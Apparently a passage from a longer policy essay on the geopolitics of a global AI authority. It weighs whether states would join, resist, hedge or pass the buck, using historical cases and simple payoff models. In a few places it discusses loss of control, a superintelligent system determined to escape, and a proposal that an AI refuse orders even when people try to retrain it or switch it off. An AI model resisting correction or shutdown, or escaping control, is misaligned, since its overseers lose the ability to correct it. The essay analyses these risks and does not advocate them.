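Some people who expect superintelligence soon make a more urgent case for joining. They see the same danger that leads Hendrycks and colleagues to predict sabotage, which is that whoever controls superintelligence could impose its will on everyone else. But they conclude that each government should try beforehand to obtain some say over how the system behaves. They expect other countries to flock to the leading country as it becomes clearer who will reach superintelligence first. Taken furthest, this reasoning leads to a single global project that most countries join.

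The followers join the likely winner mainly as insurance, so that its victory will not leave them powerless. This differs somewhat from bandwagoning for profit. The argument also allows for resistance, because some governments may have committed themselves too deeply to the wrong side and would then have reason to slow the front-runner down.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is much less hopeful about this strategy, which it calls the "Vassal's Wager". A middle power that allies with a superpower is betting that its patron will build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war along the way. Even if all of this happens, the ally will have no recourse against its patron afterwards. A successful authority would improve some of these odds, because it would already have the lead, and war between the main rivals might be less likely if they were all members.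 But members would still have no recourse against the authority unless they had some means of restraining it.

Timing is a further weakness. Governments will be surest about whom to follow when the leader is far ahead, but that is also when the leader least needs their support. Governments that join earlier may back a project that fails.

### Fear of something worse

Balance-of-threat theory gives states a separate reason to join, even without a promise of gain. A state may fear a rival's AI, or an AI that nobody controls, more than it fears the authority.

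Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be before self-interest favoured a moratorium. In their model two states each choose once, at the same time, whether to race toward superintelligence or to pause for the sake of safety. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly and with no such risk. The model has four other quantities:

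- *C* is the cost of a catastrophe to each state, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- Δ is the size of the leader's lead.
- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>), which is 50% when neither is ahead.

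If two evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races instead, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. Racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which drops below 0.5 when *C* exceeds about 1.6. So neither state has a reason to break a joint pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

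A state must fear catastrophe far more to pause while its rival races. Pausing alone cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival will probably win and may lose control. A state should pause alone only if *C* is at least about 8.9.

In general, let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *B* = 0.15/σ. A state will keep a joint pause if *C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*<sup>−*B*</sup>)*q*/0.15 − 1. It will pause alone if *C* ≥ 0.85*W*(*e*<sup>*B*</sup> − 1)*q*/0.15 − 1. These formulas give the following thresholds.

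| Conditions | Lowest *C* for keeping a joint pause | Lowest *C* for pausing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Evenly matched, *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Evenly matched, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Lead of 0.1, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | Leader 0.4, laggard 2.8 | Leader 4.3, laggard 13.4 |

For the evenly matched states in the first row, a *C* below 1.6 leads to a race, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". A *C* above 8.9 leads each state to pause whatever the other does, which they call "Safe Harmony". In "Trust", the outcome between the two thresholds, a joint pause and a race are both stable, and each state does what it expects the other to do. In a fourth outcome, "Subversion", a leader with a large enough advantage pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

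The authority would be most useful in the zone of trust, where states would rather pause together than race, and inspectors could reassure each state that the other had stopped. Below that zone, inspection would not be enough because a state would still gain by cheating. The authority would have to punish violations or compensate states for giving up the race.

In the model, when one of two states is ahead, the one behind is harder to persuade to pause. Racing raises its chance of winning from 27% to 62%, whereas the leader already has a 73% chance if both pause. The state in second place may therefore give up the most by stopping, which complicates the forecast that leaders will resist and everyone else will join. The model leaves out most countries, which are in no position to race.

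In this model, a state also gives up less by pausing than it would by joining the authority, since a pausing state may still win the contest on its own. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* instead models stopping as an outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence and nobody gains anything. A joint pause is then stable if the probability of catastrophe is above *V*/(*V* + *D*), where *V* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the risk must be above 10%. At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume, doom would have to be more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, well above the threshold of 1.6 in their model. The authority falls between the two models, because members would give up winning alone but keep a share in what the authority achieved.

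Even a state that is likely to win the race could agree to join if its share were large enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a treaty can be worth joining for a state with an 80% chance of winning, under plausible assumptions about the value of victory and the risk of doom. If an equal agreement does not satisfy the leader, the laggard can offer concessions, which could include a voting majority for the United States.

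*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise concludes that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024) described the race as a problem of trust. The agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all assume that a catastrophe would hurt the state that caused it as well as its rivals. The argument would not persuade a government that rejected this assumption or thought the chance of a catastrophe negligible.

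The decision to join therefore depends on the danger that governments perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the declaration on AI risks by 28 countries at Bletchley Park that November. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Signing a statement about risk is also much easier than giving up a national AI programme. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence will dismiss it as science fiction. They also report that in a 2023 survey 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. If officials are more sceptical than researchers, many governments may fall below the thresholds in these models even though their expert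 advisers do not.

### When the authority no longer needs its members

A state that joins for gain is relying on future benefits. Napoleon's allies found that a leader can stop providing them. The authority's members would be in a weaker position than those allies if its AI had made the members' chips, engineers and consent unnecessary. Forethought considers this problem for countries such as Britain and Japan in a future where the United States could produce 99% of the world's output. It advises them to bargain early, because they will have less to offer every year that the United States pulls further ahead.

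As one guarantee, Forethought suggests training superintelligence to refuse any order to crush other countries. To be binding, this refusal would have to survive every attempt to retrain the system, switch it off or build a more powerful replacement. A government that accepted such terms would be permanently handing military and political power to an AI, and outsiders would find it very hard to verify that the arrangement was secure. The authority's members would also want to be able to correct an AI that had gone wrong, but whoever could correct it could probably remove the refusal too.

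Members might stay valuable for longer than this scenario implies. Forethought points out that AI needs factories, physical labour and practical know-how to produce wealth, and that most of these are outside the United States. If that continued, the authority would still have to trade with its members, and they would have an economic reason to belong for as long as the trade lasted.

Momentum is a weaker guarantee, since states that joined because everyone else was joining would have no particular claim on the authority later. They might remain members out of habit or because they could no longer leave. Schweller observes that states forced into an alliance leave at the first opportunity, but a member without frontier AI might never get that chance, because the authority could stop it from building any.

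The authority would have its own reasons to suppress outside programmes and would presumably continue after it stopped needing help, so a state that joined out of fear of a rival would not depend on the authority's gratitude. But this motive for joining would weaken if the authority succeeded. The United States and the Soviet Union fell out soon after defeating Germany together. Once the authority had closed every rival programme, its own AI would be the most powerful one left to fear. By Walt's logic, a state that had joined to balance against a neighbour could then have reason to balance against the authority.

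The fear of uncontrolled AI would last longest, since a single accident could harm every country, even those the authority did not need. But such an accident would be most likely to happen at the authority itself. According to Rendall and colleagues, humans could stop a system determined to escape only before it became superintelligent. Members who joined for safety would therefore need access to the authority's laboratories, and the power to halt its work, while its systems were still weak enough to stop.

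## The view that most states would avoid choosing

A member that wants the power to halt the authority's work has joined partly to restrain it. Such a state fits neither the case for resistance nor the case for joining, because it sides with the stronger party without trusting it. The historian Paul Schroeder thought that many states in European diplomacy behaved this way, and that many others tried to avoid getting involved. If he was right, few governments would either fight the authority or support it wholeheartedly.

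### Hiding and joining to restrain

In "Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory" (1994), Schroeder examined 300 years of European politics and concluded that most threatened states had tried something other than balancing. Many hid by ignoring the danger, declaring neutrality or withdrawing until it passed. Others tried to "transcend" the conflict, Schroeder's word for settling it through shared rules or institutions. During a crisis in the Holy Roman Empire in 1785, some of the smallest German states appealed to the law and tried to form their own union because they could not stop Austria or Prussia by force. Frederick the Great then led a league of princes against Austria, which made it difficult to avoid both powers.

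A country without frontier AI might avoid dealing with the authority by not signing the treaty. Forethought's plan allows this through its category of countries in good standing. Under MAGIC, however, a country that neither joined nor policed its own cloud companies would be an obvious place to train a forbidden model, so the authority could hardly ignore it. The Netherlands could not avoid the authority under either plan, because both depend on controlling the supply of chips.

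In a 1976 essay, Schroeder had also argued that governments use alliances to control their own allies. Britain tried this with Russia during the Greek revolt against the Ottoman Empire. In 1826 and 1827 it agreed to mediate jointly with the tsar, largely to keep Russia from acting alone. Russia went to war with the Ottomans in 1828 anyway. It made only modest demands in the peace settlement, but mainly because its officials had decided that a weak Ottoman neighbour suited them.

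The euro is a closer precedent for the authority. Before it existed, the German central bank in effect set interest rates for much of Western Europe. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 promised France and other countries votes in a common central bank. The political scientist Joseph Grieco calls this strategy "binding". Weaker states draw a stronger one into an institution where they can influence it. The strategy works only if the stronger state agrees, as Germany did.

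Members of the authority could restrain it through votes, staff and delay. Votes can block a major decision, as under Forethought's plan, while staff could give a member information that voting would not. A South Korean engineer in the laboratory might learn that a new system was more capable than official reports stated. Delay would do the authority little harm while it had no competitor. If a rival project were close behind, every month would matter, and a member that could hold up a decision could demand large concessions for its consent. Members might therefore have the most influence while somebody outside the authority was still resisting it.

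A state that joins the body to restrain it also takes a risk that a hiding state does not, because the chips and engineers it contributes make the body stronger. If it also closes its own AI programme, it has little to fall back on when a vote goes against it.

### The neorealist reply

Schroeder presented these findings as evidence against neorealism, the school of thought associated with Waltz, which explains states' behaviour mainly by the absence of a government above them. In *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995), an exchange of letters, Colin and Miriam Elman reply that a state that hides is still looking after itself. It compares an external threat with its own means and picks the policy that seems safest, as neorealists assume states do. Waltz expected some failures to balance, and other neorealists, such as Robert Gilpin, expect one power to dominate for long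 periods because weaker states think a challenge would fail. The Elmans also treat binding as a cooperative form of balancing. They concede that Schroeder's evidence is a problem for Waltz's own theory, which implies that states generally balance.

Schroeder answered that a theory that fits every kind of behaviour explains none of it. Fiammenghi similarly complains in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011) that whether states balance or accept a long hegemony, the outcome confirms at least one version of realism. This objection is convincing when it comes to forecasting, because a government could join the authority, fight it or ignore it, and each could count as looking after itself. But a list of historical cases doesn't provide a forecast either without some account of when states hold back and when they act.

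### Leaving resistance to others

Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, explain why states pass the buck, leaving others to stop a rising power. Buck-passing spares a state the losses of fighting and may leave it stronger than those that fought. Waltz thought states had made this mistake before the Second World War. He blamed the First World War on the opposite mistake, chain-ganging, in which states commit themselves so firmly to their allies that one country's war drags in the rest. His theory does not predict which mistake states will make. Christensen and Snyder argue that, where there are several great powers, this depends on whether governments believe that attack or defence has the advantage.

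When attack looks easy, states commit to their allies in advance, because an ally could be defeated before help arrives. French leaders reasoned this way before 1914. After Russia gave France only lukewarm support in the Moroccan crisis of 1911, they decided that losing their ally was a greater danger than fighting over the Balkans. In 1912 Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that France would go to war if Russia did.

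If defence looks strong, a state can expect others to hold out without its help, and even a victorious aggressor to finish the war exhausted. Many leaders in the late 1930s thought defence was strong because they remembered the trenches of the First World War. Stalin declared in 1939 that the Soviet Union would not take risks for other countries' benefit. One biographer cited by Christensen and Snyder thought Stalin expected Britain and France to hold out for a long time, but France fell in six weeks.

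Governments misjudged the technology both times, underestimating defence in 1914 and attack in the late 1930s. Christensen and Snyder suggest that leaders relied too much on the lessons of their last major war, and that before 1914 they also gave too much freedom to generals who favoured offensives. They reject ideological distrust as the reason France and the Soviet Union failed to ally, because republican France had allied with tsarist Russia. Some historians blame the lack of a common border between Germany and the Soviet Union, but Stalin kept waiting after the two countries acquired one in September 1939. Christensen and Snyder's explanation is plausible, though it rests on two cases whose outcomes they already knew.

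If attack had the advantage, the authority could disable or overtake a rival project before anyone could help. Governments that expected this would have to pool their chips and engineers early. Governments that shared Mazarr's expectation of gradual progress might spend the extra time waiting for someone else to begin. Stalin could hope that a long war would exhaust Germany, but these governments could not count on the contest to exhaust the authority, which might finish with its models intact and its rival's chips added to its own.

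A state can also pass the buck only if another state is able to resist in its place. Christensen and Snyder, like Waltz, expect that neither of two rival superpowers will pass the buck, because no smaller ally could stop the other superpower alone. If China stayed outside the authority, it could not expect Brazil or Indonesia to resist on its behalf, though they could reasonably leave the resistance to China.

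### What one state's effort is worth

Suppose that preventing the authority's monopoly is worth 10 to every state, whether or not it helped, and that resisting lowers a state's payoff by 2. If the chance of success is *p* without a state's help and *p* + *d* with it, the state's expected payoff is 10*p* from waiting and 10(*p* + *d*) − 2 from resisting. Resisting is better only if the state's own effort raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points (*d* > 0.2).

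Now suppose that there are 50 small states and that each can raise the chance by 0.01.

| Number resisting | Chance of success | Value to each state that resists | Value to each state that waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 3.0 | – |
| 49 | 0.49 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −1.9 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

All 50 states would be better off resisting together than doing nothing. But a state that drops out gains 4.9 instead of 3, because it avoids the cost of resisting and lowers the chance of success by only a hundredth. Every state has the same incentive to drop out, whatever the others do, so none resists and each ends up with 0.

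A large state might act alone. If China could raise the chance that resistance succeeds from 0 to 0.3, it would gain 3 and lose 2 by resisting, for a net gain of 1. The small states would each gain 3 without doing anything. So the authority could meet serious resistance even if most states stayed out of it. According to Fiammenghi, scholars disagree about whether such a case counts as balancing. Some judge by what most states did, and others by whether the state that acted restored a rough balance.

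Even large states may wait for others to resist if none can succeed alone. Suppose there are three, and the chance of success is 0.9 if at least two resist but zero otherwise. Two that resist together each gain 7, while the third gains 9 by staying out. Each would prefer to be the third, but if each waits for the other two to resist, nobody does. Britain, France and the Soviet Union were in roughly this position in the late 1930s.

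The authority could make waiting more attractive by punishing states that resist. Forethought proposes that these states lose AI-related trade. If that raised the cost of resisting from 2 to 5, a state would resist only when doing so increased the chance of success by more than 0.5, and in this example even China would wait. A government with a large AI industry to protect might still resist, because it could value success at much more than the 10 assumed here.

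Some governments may wait without having made any such calculation. *Unanswered Threats* (Schweller, 2004) argues that states often overlook threats or respond weakly to them, and that this is most likely in fragmented states whose leaders face domestic constraints. A government waiting for better odds would probably act once they improved, but a divided one might still be unable to agree on what to do.

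### Soft balancing or ordinary bargaining

Governments that want neither to wait nor to resist openly can obstruct a dominant power without breaking with it. Interest in this grew after the Cold War, when the expected alliance against the United States did not form. By 2004–05 the United States accounted for more than 47% of the world's military spending. Paul argues in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005) that major powers balance militarily only when they fear for their sovereignty. China, Russia, France and Germany did not fear that Washington threatened theirs, partly because several of them had nuclear weapons. Lieber and Alexander's simpler explanation in *Waiting for Balancing* (2005) is that American strategy threatened only a few regimes and terrorist groups.

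Other governments still disliked American military interventions. According to Paul, they responded with soft balancing, which means forming limited diplomatic coalitions, especially at the United Nations, with an implied threat to form stronger alliances later. Paul's cases are the disputes over Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2002 and 2003. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, also includes economic measures and warns that continued American unilateralism could turn soft balancing into military balancing.

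Members of the authority could contest its rules in committee, pay their contributions late or question the legality of its inspections. It would be hard to judge whether they were balancing against it, because even close allies obstruct one another, as *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2005) shows in the American case. In the decade after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, France left NATO's military command and the main European allies gave the United States no help in Vietnam, yet they did not become its rivals.

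Brooks and Wohlforth therefore propose a stricter test, under which an action counts as soft balancing only if a state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. They compare the motive of checking American power with economic interest, regional security, disagreement over a particular policy, and domestic politics. They find no evidence of soft balancing in any of their four cases: Russia's help for Iran's nuclear programme, Russia's partnerships with China and India, military cooperation in the European Union, and opposition to the Iraq war.

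The test is sensible, but a strong state's policies can be hard to separate from its power. *Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long, 2015) describes how Latin American governments tried to establish norms against military intervention between 1898 and 1936, when the United States often intervened in the region. They objected to a policy, but only a much stronger neighbour could have pursued it. The United States accepted the principle of non-intervention in a treaty in 1936, so weak states may sometimes restrain a strong one through such norms.

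Policy and power would be even harder to separate in the authority's case, because its central policy would be to preserve its own monopoly. It may be more useful to ask what would satisfy the objecting state. If India held up the budget to get more computing time and then voted for the budget, that would be ordinary bargaining. If India kept obstructing after each concession, or would settle only for the right to train frontier models itself, it would be trying to limit the authority's power.

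### Hedging between American and Chinese AI

Many middle powers already try to avoid depending on either the United States or China alone. According to He and Feng (2023), such hedging is a way to cope with uncertainty about the future international order, and the rivalry between the two countries has made it harder since the pandemic. In AI, hedging means using both countries' technology. In 2025, for example, Saudi Arabia's state oil company Aramco was running a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek in one of its data centres, while the state-owned AI company Humain was ordering thousands of advanced chips from the American firm Nvidia.

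The United Arab Emirates found it harder to keep its options open with both the United States and China. Its leading AI company, G42, moved away from Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The country's bargain for access to American AI, which Chatham House describes, continued this shift. States can hedge more easily with models than with chips. Any government can download an open-weight model and run it alongside a foreign service, but advanced chips come from very few firms, and the United States restricts their export.

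Saudi Arabia can play suppliers against each other only while there are at least two. If the authority held all frontier AI, its members could still hedge against it by keeping spare chips, copies of older models, and engineers who worked on permitted narrow systems. These would help a country restart its own programme, but the longer the authority had been improving its systems, the further behind that country would begin. Hedging would therefore be easiest while the authority was forming and a rival project was still possible. Once the rival project closed, governments that had kept in touch with both would lose most of their choice.

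### How to recognise a hedge

A member that was hedging could for years look much like one that had accepted the authority, because both would sign the treaty, pay their contributions and admit inspectors. A better sign of commitment would be what each gave up that it could not quickly recover. A government that kept a large stock of idle chips, insisted on a short notice period for withdrawal, or moved its frontier engineers as a group into a national laboratory would be preserving its ability to leave.

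Any of these could have an innocent explanation. Japan belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has tonnes of separated plutonium, which its government says is for power reactors, but outsiders have long argued over whether it is also a hedge. The causal test that Brooks and Wohlforth apply to soft balancing would help here. A chip reserve intended for hospitals should grow with the hospitals' needs. If it grew instead whenever the authority released a more powerful system or overruled a member, hedging would be the better explanation.

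A member's conduct toward other states would also help show whether it had accepted the authority or was keeping its options open. Denying chips to a major trading partner that had broken the rules would be expensive, and a hedging government would look for reasons not to do it. The strongest evidence would come if a rival project appeared. A member that had accepted the authority would report the project and help close it, while a hedging member would probably open talks with both sides. By then, though, the authority might already need that member's support.

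## How large a lead would make resistance pointless

A government that talks to both the authority and a rival project is waiting to see which will prevail. Its choice depends partly on how far ahead the authority is. The two main views are that states balance against power, in which case a bigger lead should turn more of them against the authority, and that they follow the likely winner, in which case it should persuade more of them to join. Both effects could occur at leads of different sizes, because a government that opposes a monopoly may still give in once it sees no hope of preventing one.

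### When resisting is worth the risk

Suppose that a state values its autonomy in AI at *V*, and that resisting the authority costs it *c* whether or not it succeeds. The chance of success is *p*, and a state that resists and fails loses its autonomy altogether. A state that joins instead keeps *s*, the part of that value which the authority's terms leave it. Resisting is then worth *pV* − *c* on average, and joining is worth *s*, so the state should resist only if

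*p* > (*s* + *c*) / *V*

With *V* = 10, *c* = 2 and *s* = 4, resistance is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds 0.6. More generous terms, with *s* = 6, raise this threshold to 0.8, and harsh terms, with *s* = 1, lower it to 0.3. Once *s* reaches 8, resisting is no better than accepting the terms, even if success is certain. The value of *s* would depend on the authority's intentions, its weapons and the benefits it shared.

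The threshold also depends on how the authority treats states that resist and fail. If such a state still keeps *r*, the threshold becomes (*s* + *c* − *r*) / (*V* − *r*). With *s* = 4 and *r* = 2, it falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If the authority admits failed resisters on the same terms as everyone else, so that *r* = 4, it falls to a third. An authority that wanted to discourage resistance would therefore have reason to threaten latecomers with worse terms.

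A state's chance of success also depends on how many others resist. Suppose ten equally strong states face the choice, and each resister adds the same amount to the chance of success, an amount that shrinks as the authority's lead grows. The last three columns give the smallest number of resisters, counting the state itself, that makes resistance worthwhile.

| Added by each resister | Chance if all ten resist | Harsh terms (*s* = 1) | Middling terms (*s* = 4) | Generous terms (*s* = 6) |
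|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 5 | 9 | Never |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 7 | Never | Never |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | Never | Never | Never |

Take middling terms and the smallest lead, where each resister adds 0.09. A government that expects six others to resist should resist as well, since seven together have a chance of 0.63. If it expects only five others, it should join. General resistance can therefore sustain itself, because each state does better by resisting alongside the other nine. General submission can also sustain itself, because a state that resisted alone would have a chance of only 0.09. (The example leaves out free riding, since a state that joins keeps only *s* even if the others win.)

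Ten governments with the same interests, facing the same lead, might all resist or all join, depending on what they expected of one another. This makes history harder to interpret, because when every state submits to a strong power, the power may have been too strong to resist, or each state may have given in because it expected the others to.

As the authority's lead grows, resistance becomes fragile before it becomes hopeless. When each resister adds 0.07, ten states offered middling terms can still hold out, but two departures are enough to end the coalition. When each adds 0.05, even all ten together fall short. A generous authority could end resistance with a smaller lead than a harsh one. At 0.07, ten states could rationally fight a harsh authority but would have no reason to fight a generous one.

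Governments can also misjudge the support they will get. Austria would have preferred to fight Napoleon in 1809 as part of a coalition. According to Fiammenghi, Metternich returned from Paris with encouraging news and won the argument for war, but Austria fought almost alone and lost.

### The security curve

Fiammenghi's "security curve" combines the two effects of power. It shows how a state's security, meaning its probability of survival, changes with its power relative to other states. As power increases, security first rises, then falls, then rises again.

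When a weak state grows stronger, it becomes a more useful ally, and its opponents do not yet fear it enough to organise against it. Once its alliance can deter an attack, further growth helps its allies less and gives it more control over them. Some of them leave, which encourages its rivals. Neutral states begin to worry about what would happen to them if one side won outright, so they take sides. Past a point that Fiammenghi calls the "security threshold", the state loses more from the defections and new enemies that its growth provokes than it gains from the growth itself.

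If the leader keeps growing, it may reach a point where no state or group of states could defeat it. Fiammenghi calls this the "absolute security threshold". Opposition is then useless, and the remaining states align with the leader.

On this account, the effect on the leader's safety is what matters, regardless of how many states are on each side. Denmark and Saxony could do little to protect or endanger Napoleon, but Austria, Britain and Russia could threaten his survival. France was less secure in 1807, when it was the strongest power in Europe, than in 1739, when it was not. Germany was much stronger in 1905 than in 1887 but less safe, because it had lost the protection of Bismarck's network of treaties.

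These comparisons support the falling part of the curve better than its final rise, for which Fiammenghi's main examples are Macedon and Rome. The curve also has no units, so nobody can use it to work out whether the authority would need a lead of six months or five years, and a historian could place either threshold to fit the outcome. It is more useful as a description of the stages the authority's founders would have to get through.

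A great power can choose to stop gaining power near the peak of the curve. Fiammenghi thinks Britain and Russia did so after 1815, when either might have tried to dominate Europe. The authority could not make the same choice about AI, because its purpose is to stay ahead of everyone and stop others from catching up. It could limit its other powers, but it would still have to pass through the dangerous middle of the curve or find a way to skip it.

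A global AI authority might skip the stage at which growing power provokes resistance, because a body founded by treaty can acquire its power all at once. Napoleon's France had to defeat its neighbours one at a time, and after each victory the rest had more warning. If the American and Chinese governments merged their leading AI projects on an agreed date, the authority would begin with most of the world's frontier AI, and the two states best able to oppose it would be members. Fiammenghi allows that a power may rise too quickly for effective opposition to form. Forethought's smaller club, with China outside, would find this harder because its strongest opponent could watch it grow.

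### Coalitions on land and at sea

The history of European alliances provides some support for the first threshold. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) reports that the great powers systematically balanced against the leading land power when it came close to dominating Europe, but not when it was weaker. If the authority resembled a land power, it might therefore meet little resistance while its lead was modest and much more as it approached a monopoly.

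Levy and Thompson found in their later study that a larger lead at sea was associated with less opposition. They conclude that balance-of-power theory applies to Europe, and perhaps to other self-contained continents, but not to the global maritime system.

This pattern could mean that other states thought the leading navy was too strong to challenge, or that they saw no need to challenge it. The second reading is closer to Levy and Thompson's own explanation, that sea powers wanted markets more than territory. If naval strength discouraged coalitions, a large enough lead in AI should discourage resistance to the authority. But if coalitions didn't form because sea powers had little interest in taking territory, even an enormous lead would not protect an authority whose demands other states found intolerable.

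Sea powers are also hard to compare with land powers. A navy with half the world's warships threatens Austria less than an army of the same relative size would, because it cannot march on Vienna. Britain, the leading sea power for much of the period, usually kept a small army, so we cannot tell from the record how its neighbours would have reacted to a large one. Counts of alliances also miss states that respond by building their own ships, as Germany did from 1898. And naval supremacy did not always protect Britain from coalitions, since France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought it during the American War of Independence.

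### Rome, and state systems outside Europe

No state conquered the whole of modern Europe, so its history offers little evidence about what happens after balancing fails. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) presents eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years and finds no general tendency for state systems to return to balance. In ancient China, for example, Qin defeated its last major rival in 221 BC and ruled the whole system. *Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents the same research programme's work as a book.

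The eight cases show that Europe's experience is not a universal rule, and that states sometimes wait too long or fail to combine. Eight cases cannot show how often domination succeeds, especially since great empires tend to leave more records than the leagues that stopped would-be empires.

Rome's conquest of Italy is an example of both resistance and its aftermath. According to the historian Devereaux, in *Collections* (2023), Samnites, Etruscans and Gauls formed a grand coalition against Rome in the Third Samnite War (298–290 BC) and lost. The Greek cities of the south then brought in Pyrrhus, a king from across the Adriatic, who also failed. Rome's neighbours had reason to oppose it as long as they could hope to contain it. After these two failures, Rome's dominance in Italy was no longer in doubt, and each neighbour did better to support it and keep some autonomy as a client.

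Rome's victories over two coalitions lowered *p* in the formula for everyone who might have resisted. The Italians had seen both coalitions lose, so no one had to persuade them that Rome was stronger. The victories also removed potential partners, so each remaining city could expect less help than the one before.

Devereaux adds that such alignment can reverse just as quickly if the leader stumbles. In the last decades of the seventh century BC, subject peoples and tributary neighbours turned on the Assyrian empire at almost the same time, and it collapsed. The reversal may be only partial, as it was for Rome. After Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, Capua and much of southern Italy changed sides, but most of Rome's allies in central Italy did not. Some probably doubted that Hannibal would win, and others may have valued the terms Rome had given them.

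An authority that relied only on its lead to discourage resistance could collapse quickly, as the Assyrian empire did, if that lead shrank. Dozens of governments might realize at the same moment that they could resist if a secret project suddenly matched the authority's best system, or if the authority had a serious accident in its own laboratories. Members content with their terms would be slower to leave.

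### The United States after 1991

The end of the Cold War left the United States far stronger than any other country. Waltz and Christopher Layne predicted that new great powers would soon rise to balance it. Layne conceded in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) that the prediction had been wrong, and gave three reasons. The next most powerful states had felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to oppose it. Russia, China, Germany and Japan, the likely opponents, all had internal problems. And a power that already dominates is harder to balance against than one that is still rising.

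William Wohlforth offers a simpler explanation. He argues that once power is concentrated enough in the strongest state, balancing becomes "prohibitively costly", a claim Layne quotes and disputes. Wohlforth's cutoff is close to Fiammenghi's absolute threshold. Walt takes an intermediate position in *Alliances in a Unipolar World* (2008). He argues that lesser powers worry about a single dominant state but find it hard to act together, so they will probably avoid military balancing unless the dominant state tries to expand. He also expects bandwagoning to remain rare. Weak states ally with the dominant power mainly to get help against local enemies.

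By this reasoning, a lead might end open resistance without producing much loyalty. Many governments could accept the authority because they have no coalition to join, and use it against their neighbours when they can.

Devereaux thinks the motives for balancing have weakened. In farming societies, a successful war of conquest brought a higher return than investing at home, so most states had something to gain from upsetting the existing order. Industrial war destroys the factories that the victor hopes to seize, and rich countries now do better by building their own. As evidence, Devereaux notes that six of the world's ten largest economies in 2023 were close American allies, while China's only ally was North Korea. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, an overwhelming majority of respondents said the United States interfered in other countries, but nearly two thirds said it contributed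 to peace and stability.

Those figures fit Wohlforth's explanation about as well as Devereaux's, and they also fit Lieber and Alexander's argument that American strategy threatened few governments. After 1991 the United States was overwhelmingly strong, far from most other major powers, democratic, and useful to its allies, and its main rival had just collapsed. One case cannot show which of these conditions kept other states from combining against it. The authority would also be overwhelmingly strong, but it might meet none of the other conditions.

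Layne doubts that the calm will last. In Layne's view, China's leaders were following a strategy of "economic prebalancing", in which a state closes the economic and technological gap first and builds up its arms later. Layne also describes "leash-slipping", in which states that do not fear an attack still build up their forces to pursue an independent foreign policy. The United States tolerated a good deal of both. The authority could not tolerate either in frontier AI, because it would exist to prevent states from catching up. A state that might have spent twenty years preparing to challenge the United States would have to challenge the authority early or give up.

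American power also had limits. Layne notes that by 2006 the United States had failed to make either North Korea or Iran stop its nuclear programme. A lead may be large enough to deter any coalition but too small to stop one determined government from building something forbidden, and the authority would need to do both.

### Measuring the lead in time

The Italian cities could judge Rome's strength from its battles, and European governments could roughly count Napoleon's soldiers. AI's abilities are much harder to measure, and Rendall and colleagues add that existing tests of them are imprecise and often misleading. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers.

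*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes opposing views on how to deal with this uncertainty. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states must guess at each other's progress. Much of that progress takes place in private data, code and computing clusters, often at companies whose plans differ from their governments'. Kreps would therefore prefer development to be fast and fairly open. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is dangerous, because competitors under pressure neglect safety and security.

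The two also disagree on timing. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Part of the gap comes from their definitions, but if specialists writing for the same volume can differ by more than a decade, governments may struggle to agree on how close the authority is to an unbeatable lead.

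Extending the ten-state example shows how little time states might have to organize resistance. Suppose the terms are middling and each resister at first adds 0.09 to the chance of success, but this amount falls by 0.02 a year. After 18 months it reaches 0.06, and even ten states acting together no longer have a good enough chance. If they need a year to negotiate an alliance, they must start within the first six months, while the danger still looks modest.

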